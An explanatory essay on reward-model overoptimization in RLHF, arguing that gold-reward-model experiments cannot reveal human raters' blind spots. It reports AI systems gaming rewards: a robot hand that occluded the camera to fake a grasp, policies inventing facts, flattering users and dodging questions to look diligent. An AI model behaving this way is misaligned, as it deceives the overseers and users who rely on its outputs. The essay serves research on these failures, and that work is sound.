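# Why synthetic gold-reward-model overoptimization experiments miss human blind spots

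## How reward models replace raters, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures it will often reward behaviour that satisfies nobody. The researchers instead trained simulated robots and Atari game players by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. Later work applied the method to language models that summarize texts, answer questions and act as general assistants.

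People are too slow to supply the enormous number of judgments this kind of training needs. The usual remedy is a reward model, a second network that learns to predict what the human raters would prefer and then does most of the scoring. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. Those choices took a person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours, with the reward model alone supplying the score for nearly all of that time.

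The trained system can learn any error the reward model makes. The reward model can give a high score to something that any person would reject on sight, or it can repeat a mistake that people make too. The standard experiment on such errors replaces the raters with a larger learned model, which makes the experiment affordable but leaves out the people whose mistakes the reward model might repeat.

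### The training pipeline

Suppose someone asks a language model how many days there are from 20 February to 5 March 2024, and the model writes two answers. Answer A reads "14 days." Answer B reads "February has 28 days, so 8 days remain after the 20th. Adding 5 days of March gives 13 days." Answer A is right, because 2024 was a leap year.

Training starts with a rater comparing the two answers to pick the better one. This rater is in a hurry, does not think of leap years, and likes that B shows its working, so they pick B. The developers store the choice and collect many thousands of similar comparisons on other prompts.

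They then fit a reward model to the stored choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs from GPT-3 language models by adding an output that produces this number. If P(A) and P(B) are the scores of the two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a rater picks B is

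Pr(B over A) = exp P(B) / (exp P(A) + exp P(B)).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. A lead of one point for B means a 73% chance that the rater picks B, and a lead of two points means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. Fitting adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices the raters made, by minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. When a rater picks B, fitting therefore raises P(B) and lowers P(A), and it does the same for answers that resemble them.

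The last step is optimization. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, the rule that turns prompts into outputs. Developers can leave the policy unchanged, sample n answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Or they can use reinforcement learning to change the policy gradually so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods select for P. The rater doesn't judge the new answers unless the developers collect fresh comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training.

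Four quantities are at work here, or in experiments that imitate the process, and the rest of the discussion depends on keeping them apart.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Which answer comes out ahead in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R* | True quality: what raters would say with full knowledge and unlimited time, or a checkable right answer where one exists | A |
| H | Rater approval: what real raters say under the time and information they have | B |
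| G | The score from a gold reward model, a fixed learned model that takes the raters' place in simulations and counts as the truth there | Probably B, if similar raters supplied its training data |
| P | The score from the proxy reward model, the one that the policy is trained to satisfy | B, if the fit to H is good |

R* and H can differ widely for ordinary reasons. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of each task before comparing pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair.

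### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to a 1996 work by Keith Hoskin. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about reward models, one speaker had once resolved to read as many pages a day as possible. Pages per day had been a fair sign of serious reading, but once it became the goal, the speaker drifted towards light books that read quickly.

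RLHF optimizes the reward model's score, P. At first, answers with higher scores are better, because the reward model has learned much of what people want. Later, the gains in P come increasingly from answers whose scores are too high, and quality stalls or falls. Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where the thing it stands for stops improving. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an overoptimized policy does get better at earning reward, on new prompts as well as old, but the reward no longer matches what users want.

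A reward model that is right on average protects less than one might expect, because optimization searches for the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score high either because it is good or because the model overrated it. The speakers in the dialogue disagree about how to describe this problem. One holds that Goodhart's law concerns generalization: an approximation does no harm so long as it is roughly right everywhere, and the danger lies in regions where it is wildly wrong. The other offers the page count as a counterexample, since light books are not unusual. Lambert, in lecture slides that accompany the textbook, disagrees with the first speaker and calls overoptimization a problem of measurement, not generalization. Both descriptions fit some cases, and it helps to ask where in the pipeline the error entered.

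### Three gaps

Leo Gao announced the 2022 paper on an online forum. A reply below his post distinguishes three gaps between what people want and what the trained policy does.

The gap between intent and data is the mismatch between what a rater wanted and the choice they recorded. The reply describes it as things that merely look good to a person "given the sensors they have". In the date example, the rater wanted the right number of days but chose the wrong one, so the label was wrong before any reward model existed.

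A gap between the data and the reward model arises when the labels are correct but the model learns the wrong pattern from them. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If raters choose informative answers, and informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length. Optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

The gap between training and test distributions can cause errors even when the original comparisons contain no mistakes. Suppose that longer answers were always better among those the raters compared, so the reward model correctly scored them higher. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that set. The extra length no longer helps, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments, where their optimized policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have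 been preferable.

More labels and a larger reward model should narrow the second gap. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers should narrow the third, because they show raters the strange new outputs. Neither remedy helps with the first, since even a perfect reward model, tested on exactly the right answers, would reproduce the raters' errors. The reply makes a similar point about regularization, the practice of favouring simpler models: it probably helps a lot, but it fails when the data are "broken in some way". Gao writes in the post that the paper's setup does not directly capture a mismatch between labels and human intent, and that this mismatch plausibly makes up most of the difficulty of specifying an objective that matches what people want.

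### Blind spots

The best-known example of the first gap comes from 2017 work on simulated robots. OpenAI wanted a robot hand to grasp an object, and raters judged its attempts on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it, and the raters rewarded this. In the terms above, H was high and R* was low. P was also high, which was correct if a reward model's job is to predict raters.

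OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made it easy for raters to judge depth. This changed what the raters could see without changing the learning method. The evidence is limited to a short clip in an announcement, with no count of how many raters were fooled or how often. Still, it shows that raters can train a system to deceive them without anyone intending it, even when the policy isn't very capable.

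A blind spot is a kind of flaw that raters systematically, rather than randomly, fail to notice, so they approve outputs they would otherwise reject. If 1,000 raters all remember the leap year but make one choice in ten at random, about 950 of them pick A, and the fitted reward model puts A well ahead. If 700 of the 1,000 instead forget the leap year and pick B, the formula given earlier puts B about 0.85 points ahead of A. In both cases, more labels from the same population only make the result more certain. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. That correction treats mistakes as equally likely in either direction, so it cannot fix a bias toward one answer.

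The dialogue on biased ratings opens with a passage in which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls human raters' errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable". If he is right, the model that best predicts human ratings has learned these errors along with the raters' preferences. Yudkowsky also draws far graver conclusions about advanced AI from this, which one speaker in the dialogue questions at length, but the statistical point does not depend on them.

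Raters can also disagree because their tastes differ. Two people who know everything relevant may still disagree about which of two jokes is funnier. Asking raters again, and explaining any flaw they missed, can distinguish taste from random errors and blind spots. Someone who clicked at random will usually correct the choice on a second look. Someone with a blind spot will repeat the mistake until another person points out the flaw, while someone expressing a taste will keep the same preference even after the explanation. Some preferences could be either taste or a blind spot. A rater who favours a confident tone may simply enjoy it, which is taste, or may mistake confidence for accuracy, which is a blind spot.

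### Inherited errors and model-only errors

An inherited error is an output that a reward model overrates because the raters it learned from overrate it too. The robot hand and the 13-day answer are both examples. A model-only error is an output that a reward model overrates but raters would immediately mark down. For example, the textbook on RLHF mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because of some numerical quirk in the reward model.

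Broadly, the gap between intent and data produces inherited errors and the other two produce model-only errors, but an inherited error can grow into a model-only one. Raters may slightly overrate long answers, and the reward model may extend that preference to answers so long that the same raters would lose patience. The textbook also lists verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Those could be either kind of error, and the score P can't be used to tell which. That requires finding out how people judge the same answers, and then whether their judgments are right. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), complained along these lines that RLHF aims at what looks good to humans instead of at solving the problem and, separately, that a policy that trains for too long learns to game the reward model.

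New labels correct the reward model only where raters notice the error. When a policy starts to repeat rare tokens, the next person to read its output marks it down, and the new label corrects the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. When an error falls in a blind spot, however, raters approve the output. Over many rounds, training removes the misrepresentations that raters catch and strengthens those they miss. It also rewards work that is simply good, so the process need not end in wholesale deception, and the balance depends on how common blind spots are and how easily a policy finds them. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* compares the situation to a software company whose executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers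 fix some bugs and stop the program from reporting the others, so the dashboard improves while customers still run into the unreported bugs.

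## The experiment with a gold reward model and what its curves measure

Anyone training a policy against a reward model wants to know when to stop, but the score P doesn't show when the quality of the policy's outputs peaks. The direct way to find that point is to have people judge outputs from many stages of training. Gao and colleagues wanted to find it for a range of reward models, and human judgments on that scale are expensive, so they used a gold reward model instead of human raters.

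### How the experiment works

The researchers built on InstructGPT, GPT-3 language models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. In most runs their policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, whose count is the usual measure of its size). They first trained it to imitate answers that people wrote.

The gold model is InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons, so its scores derive indirectly from human judgments. Within the experiment, though, its score G counts as the truth, and nobody checks it.

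The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking whichever answer had the higher G. The researchers held back a tenth of these for testing. The labels contain no noise, so an answer that scores 0.51 always beats one that scores 0.50, where real raters would split almost evenly. The researchers also tried drawing labels at random, but the results were noisier.

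Next they trained proxy reward models on these labels, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They dropped two smaller models that did hardly better than chance. Then they optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The gold model also scored the resulting answers, but neither method used its scores to select or reward anything.

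To make the scores comparable, the researchers shifted them so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled G to a standard deviation of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

Gao and colleagues show the answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as best-of-n selection against a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model gets stronger.

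| Samples (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | P | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A sentence about potholes and road damage | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between 10 and 100 samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer changes from the right one to nonsense, and the gold score drops. This is a small example of overoptimization. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, though most people who know the riddle would presumably disagree. One riddle proves little, and the researchers warn that single questions do not follow the clean trend that appears in averages over many. But it does show that G is the output of another learned model, with errors of its own.

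### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To draw a curve, the researchers needed to measure how much optimization the policy had undergone, so they used the KL distance between the trained policy and the starting one. Each output from the trained policy has a probability under both policies. The KL distance is the natural logarithm of the trained policy's probability divided by the starting policy's, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. Its units are called nats.

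OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a simple policy that samples from the starting policy until an output falls in a chosen subset. Its distance from the starting policy is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability, so accepting only outputs from the top eighth gives a distance of log 8, or about 2.1 nats.

For best-of-n the distance follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

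To see why, we can rank all the answers the starting policy might write by P and let u be the share that a given answer beats. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

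The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Language models sometimes repeat answers, and selection then changes their output less than the formula implies. If a policy always replies "A sponge", picking the best of a thousand samples changes nothing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) therefore gives the formula as a bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami and colleagues, 2024) proposes an estimator that should be closer to the actual distance. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, which probably does little harm when answers are long and varied.

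### The two fitted laws

Write d for the square root of the KL distance. Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow two short formulas:

Best-of-n: G(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data for each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first and β sets how strongly the losses build up.

To illustrate the best-of-n law with invented numbers, let α = 1 and β = 0.2. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. That is a KL distance of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gold score there is α²/(4β) = 1.25.

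| Samples (n) | KL distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Four samples give more than half of the possible gain in gold score. Going from 256 to 1,400 adds almost nothing, and continuing past the optimum to 60,000 lowers the score only slightly. The score would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

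Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, since each step builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its law peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The numbers from the example would put this peak near d = 55, so coefficients from one law can't be used in the other. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers think it probably fails close to that point. They tried versions without this defect, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra parameter.

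The researchers found both formulas by trying different curves until some fitted, so the formulas might match only the data used to choose them. One test removes much of that doubt. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and the gold scores still followed it when they extended the runs to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The proxy scores rise almost linearly with d, but no formula the researchers tried fitted them well.

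The first term now has some theoretical support too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) modelled the true scores of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that no policy at KL distance K can gain more than σ√(2K), or about 1.41σ times d. Even with a perfect proxy, therefore, the gain can grow at most in proportion to d, and the second term is the loss from using an imperfect one.

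### What changes the curve

Larger proxies lead to higher gold scores. With the policy size held fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes and vary only β. A developer could thus use results from a few small proxies to estimate the peak gold score with a larger one.

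More data also helps, but the researchers found no clean law for the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Aouad and colleagues proposed one four years later, from an experiment with the same design that used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score attainable with a proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fitted about as well as the plain logarithm (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), and both fitted much better than a straight line (0.571). In their theory, doubling the data justifies moving the policy at most about 0.7 nats further.

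Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than they expected. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and, unsurprisingly, gained less. Both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between P and G, even though one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers present the comparison as a brief exploration.

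The result on the KL penalty matters more in practice. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty let the policy reach a higher P at any given distance but did not change G. A run with the penalty settled at an earlier point on the same gold curve, so stopping an ordinary run early would have achieved the same gold score. A commenter on the forum post found this puzzling, since it means that the two procedures produce different policies that happen to get the same gold score. Leo Gao had no firm explanation, but guessed that the penalized runs, which need many more steps to cover the same distance, do "something weird" in the extra steps. He cautioned that other training settings had given different results.

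Later work fits the early-stopping account. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) kept a KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, and the gold score leveled off instead of falling. They attribute this to the penalty. When they loosened it, the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under two stricter settings. There was still a good deal of exploitation despite the plateau, since by the end between 41% and 66% of the gain in P had no counterpart in G.

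KL distance is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Some changes to a policy increase KL distance without affecting either score, while small, targeted changes can affect both a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted G against P, the two methods looked much more alike.

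### Why the gold score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues used a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to explain the shape of the curves. The taxonomy divides Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent error Z. Answers with a high P then tend to have both a high G and a lucky error, so G disappoints. If G and Z are normally distributed, the expected gold score of answers with proxy score p is

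E[G | P = p] = E[G] + (p − E[G] − E[Z]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)).

If G and the error both average zero and have variances of 1 and 0.25, the ratio is 0.8. Answers that score 2 on the proxy then average 1.6 on the gold model, and answers that score 4 average 3.2. Selecting for a high proxy score raises G and the error in proportion to their variances. Under these assumptions, the average G rises more slowly than P but never falls, so noise of this kind cannot explain a peak in the gold score.

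The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where the link between P and G weakens or breaks on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. This corresponds to the gap between training and test distributions described in the previous section.

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. It attributes β mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this interpretation, the steady fall in β as the proxy gets larger means that larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Causal Goodhart, in which a feature such as length correlates with quality without producing it, would look like regressional Goodhart in these curves.

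A commenter on the forum doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Leo Gao replied that some regressional loss does separate cleanly but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

The split has a consequence for collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose developers divide a run into k rounds and train a new proxy at the start of each. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, each round covers d/k, and the final gold score becomes

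G = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k, which offsets part of the extremal loss but does not change the regressional loss. The assumptions are strong, and the formula must break down when the rounds are very short. The calculation also assumes that each new batch of labels is correct, which is true by definition in this experiment.

Adversarial Goodhart, where the policy actively manipulates the proxy, does not appear in the results. The researchers judged their models too weak to do this. They expected that later systems might, possibly with an abrupt break in the trends, and advised caution about extrapolating the scaling laws to such systems.

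### The case for a learned judge

There are good reasons beyond convenience to replace people with a network in an experiment about human feedback, even though this may seem to remove what the experiment is meant to study.

The first reason to use a gold model instead of human raters is the number of judgments needed. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 judgments. A ten-point curve would therefore need 25,000, and curves for eight proxies would need 200,000, even without varying the data or the policy. Fitting a scaling law also requires measuring small differences accurately. In the worked example, the whole drop from the peak to n = 60,000 is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A gold model can score any number of answers by the same standard. For their evaluation, Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128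 prompts, more than a million in all.

The simulation also lets researchers isolate the two gaps between the labels and the trained policy, and vary them one at a time. With human data, a proxy may disagree with a rater because the proxy is wrong or because the rater clicked carelessly. In the simulation, the labels match G exactly, so any disagreement is the proxy's error.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) offers the best answer to the objection that a network is too easy for another network to imitate. In practice, a large reward model is trained to imitate something far larger and more complicated, which the paper calls the "human RM". Training a small proxy to imitate a powerful gold model recreates that gap on a smaller scale. For this to work, the gold model only has to be too complex for the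 proxy to fit; it does not have to share people's preferences. A proxy of 12 million parameters is very unlikely to reproduce a gold model of 6 billion.

This design is good for studying how a reward model breaks down when it has learned its labels imperfectly, and human labels could hardly have produced a result like the successful prediction at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues do note one weakness even for this purpose. Reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may track a gold model more closely than it would track people, and the curves may not carry over to people.

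"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes the gap between intent and data as the main limitation of its setup, which does not capture that gap. Its examples include labellers choosing an option that only appears to match their intent, as with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object, and philosophical puzzles about what a person's preferences are. The gap cannot arise in the experiment because the gold model's labels are not an attempt to express anyone's intent.

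When someone on the forum asked about trends in the text of the overoptimized answers, Leo Gao pointed to the example in the appendix and said the researchers had not done much of that kind of analysis. The curves measure how much the proxy overrates the answers by the gold model's standard, not whether a person reading the same answers would have noticed anything wrong.

### Gold models since 2022

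Researchers still use the design, for the original purpose of measuring overoptimization and, more often, to test remedies for it.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for drift in the policy's answers by refitting the proxy with more weight on the old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now, which requires no new labels. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold, this raised a small summarization model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. When they repeated the test with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. It is reassuring that the improvement held with a different judge, although that judge is also a language model.

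Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two 8-billion-parameter gold models from different families. Unusually, they also examined what the policies learned to do. One of their proxies rewarded confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other rewarded appearing diligent, and policies trained against it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

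Both proxies also failed to penalize sycophancy, in this case agreement with a user's wrong suggestion. They scored answers that agreed about as high as answers that did not, while the gold models scored the agreeing answers 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The experiment has no data on whether hurried raters would have caught the error.

More training data reduced overoptimization, consistent with the 2022 finding. With best-of-64, the share of the proxy's gain that did not appear in the gold models' scores fell from 42% to 17% as the number of training comparisons rose from 5,000 to 80,000. These figures again measure errors relative to the gold models.

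*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) applies the design to creative writing, where answers can't be checked for correctness. A generative reward model is a language model that compares two texts and writes its verdict. The researchers trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then trained smaller judges on the gold model's verdicts. Some gave only a verdict, while others first wrote out their reasoning.

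The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached the higher peak gold rating. With reasoning judges, the largest policy also peaked earliest in training, at around step 130, compared with step 320 for a policy half its size. This seems to conflict with the 2022 result on policy size, though the earlier work measured KL distance rather than training steps.

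Raychev and colleagues limit their main result to the gold model they used and do not extend it to human judgments of quality. The gold model is itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family as the proxies, so it may favour policies trained by similar judges. When they asked a different, larger model to compare outputs from two of the settings, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy at its peak gold rating opened with the same line, which a person would notice at once after reading ten in a row but could not detect from a single story.

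*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a gold model agrees with people on ordinary outputs. The paper studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and fits the curve from the 2022 paper to the results. Its gold model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons of summaries and chatbot replies. On held-out comparisons, it picked the same answer as the human 75.2% of the time, which the paper describes as a high correlation with human preferences.

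The gold model, which the experiment treats as the truth, contradicts the recorded human choice in about one comparison in four. Disagreement among raters could explain this. If three raters in four would choose the same answer on every pair, a model that always sided with the majority would match 75% of the recorded choices, and no model could do better. But it is equally possible that raters agree on nearly everything and the gold model gets a quarter of the pairs wrong. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often two raters agree on the same pairs, which Nguyen and colleagues do not report.

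The uncertainty is large compared with the effects that such experiments measure. On the chatbot data, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose beat the standard one by about three percentage points, and that gain could come entirely from comparisons where a reward model and people disagree. Their results also depended on the judge. A variant that discourages long answers ranked second of five methods when a trained reward model judged, with a win rate of 83.9%, but last when GPT-4 judged, with 58.0%.

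The 75.2% agreement also applies only to the pairs in the dataset. Optimization produces answers unlike those, and agreement on them could be lower. Even a higher figure would not show that the gold model's judgments are correct, since the recorded choices include the raters' own mistakes.

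## Why the same curve fits opposite facts about raters

A gold score can mislead because the gold model disagrees with the raters it replaces or because the raters themselves misjudge the output. The experiment cannot detect either error, because it involves no raters and no answer key. The same curve can therefore fit raters who catch nearly every mistake and raters who miss half of them.

### What the experiment observes

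Suppose that true quality R*, rater approval H, the gold score G and the proxy score P all use the same scale from 0 to 1. The proxy's total error on an output then splits into three parts:

R* − P = (R* − H) + (H − G) + (G − P).

R* − H is the raters' error, which includes their blind spots. H − G is the gold model's failure to match the raters, and G − P is the proxy's failure to match the gold model. The wrong answer of 13 days from the first section has a true quality of 0. If 70% of raters approve it, and the gold model scores it 0.7 and the proxy scores it 0.8, the total error is −0.8, but the experiment shows only G − P, which is −0.1.

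Gao and colleagues used the gold model, G, to label the training pairs and again to score the optimized answers. Every point on their curves therefore depends on G, the starting policy, the prompts and the training settings. Raters influenced G before the experiment began, when OpenAI trained it on their comparisons, but many different populations of raters could have led to much the same model. A rerun with the same G would give the same curve whether those raters had missed most factual errors or none.

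### Two training runs with the same approval

The most favourable case for the design is a gold model that matches raters on every output, so H − G is always zero. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions. Before training, 50 answers are right, and raters accept all of these and 10 of the wrong ones. Training could lead to case A or case B.

| | Before training | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
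| Right answers | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong answers that raters reject | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Approval, from raters and gold model alike | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 17% | 50% |

Approval rises from 60 to 75 in both cases. In case A, the policy answers 20 more questions correctly. In case B, it answers no more questions correctly, but raters accept 15 more of its wrong answers. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, falls slightly in case A and more than doubles in case B. The chance that an approved answer is wrong starts at one in six, then falls to one in fifteen in case A and rises to one in three in case B.

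An approval of 75 is the number of right answers plus the number of wrong answers that raters accepted, so anywhere from 0 to 75 of the answers could be right. More prompts or samples would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't separate the two numbers.

A fall in the gold score is just as ambiguous. A gold model trained on raters who forget leap years will probably score the answer of 13 days higher. If a policy learned to count 29 February, its gold score on such questions would drop as its answers improved. The gold score and true quality therefore need not peak at the same point.

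### Where an overrated answer can fall

In practice, the gold model will match raters on some outputs and not others. A wrong output that the proxy overrates falls into one of four cases.

| | Raters would approve | Raters would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **High gold score** | An inherited blind spot. The curve rises, and the output would fool raters too. | An error that the gold model shares with the proxy. The curve rises, though raters would object. |
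| **Low gold score** | A blind spot that the gold model did not learn. The curve falls, though raters would see nothing wrong. | An error of the proxy alone. The curve falls, and raters would agree. |

The gold curve combines the two cells in each row, while blind spots concern the columns. Suppose an optimized policy writes 40 wrong answers that the proxy overrates, and the gold model scores 10 of them high and 30 low. Anywhere from 0 to 40 of them could still fool raters. A falling gold curve therefore doesn't show that the errors are in the bottom right cell, where outputs have become visibly bad, although people usually read it that way.

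The 13-day answer belongs in the top left cell, and the riddle answer "pothole," which outscored "sponge," probably belongs in the top right. Other real errors are harder to place. The sycophantic answers that Wang and colleagues' gold models scored lower belong in the bottom row but could go in either column.

The bottom left cell also affects training. If the gold model penalizes a flaw, its labels give the proxy a chance to learn to avoid it. If real raters missed the flaw, their labels would either favor it or be unaffected by it. A gold model that penalizes flaws raters miss would therefore make training look safer than it is.

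### Human labels, larger proxies and the shape of the curve

Because the gold model learned from human comparisons, its judgments resemble people's to a degree on ordinary outputs. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a toolkit for simulating human feedback, uses language models as annotators and finds that they agree well with human annotators. They also share some human biases, such as a preference for long answers and lists. But the simulated annotators have biases of their own, favouring whichever answer comes first in the prompt and answers from the model that the simulator runs on.

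Human labels leave much of what a reward model prefers undetermined. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. They scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same human preferences, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. At least some of what a gold model prefers therefore comes from its pretraining rather than its raters.

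The labels may also be only an indirect measure of human judgment. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues learned from Reddit votes, and nobody had compared the stories in each pair side by side. They note that its agreement with votes on stories written by people does not show that it is reliable on stories a policy writes later. Their reasoning judges matched the gold model better on fixed stories but usually trained worse policies. Similarly, a gold model that agrees with people on a fixed set could be a poor guide to their preferences among stories a policy writes.

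Even if the gold model copied raters perfectly, we would only be back to cases A and B. H − G would be zero, but R* − H would still be hidden, and every blind spot would raise the curve. The reply supports treating G as a rough guide to rater approval on ordinary outputs, but gives no reason to treat it as a measure of quality.

Some researchers instead defend the gold model by its size. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies using a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers by the fact that its proxies are based on much smaller models, of 70 and 160 million. Size is a good reason to trust the measurement of G − P, as Ackermann and colleagues argue, but it doesn't show whether the gold model misses the same flaws as people.

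Larger proxies and more data reduce overoptimization, but only relative to the gold model. A commenter on the forum post about the 2022 paper pointed out that a very large proxy with plenty of data should closely approximate the gold model. In the limit, P equals G and the gap that the experiment measures disappears. The total error is then R* − G, which still includes all the raters' mistakes that the gold model inherited.

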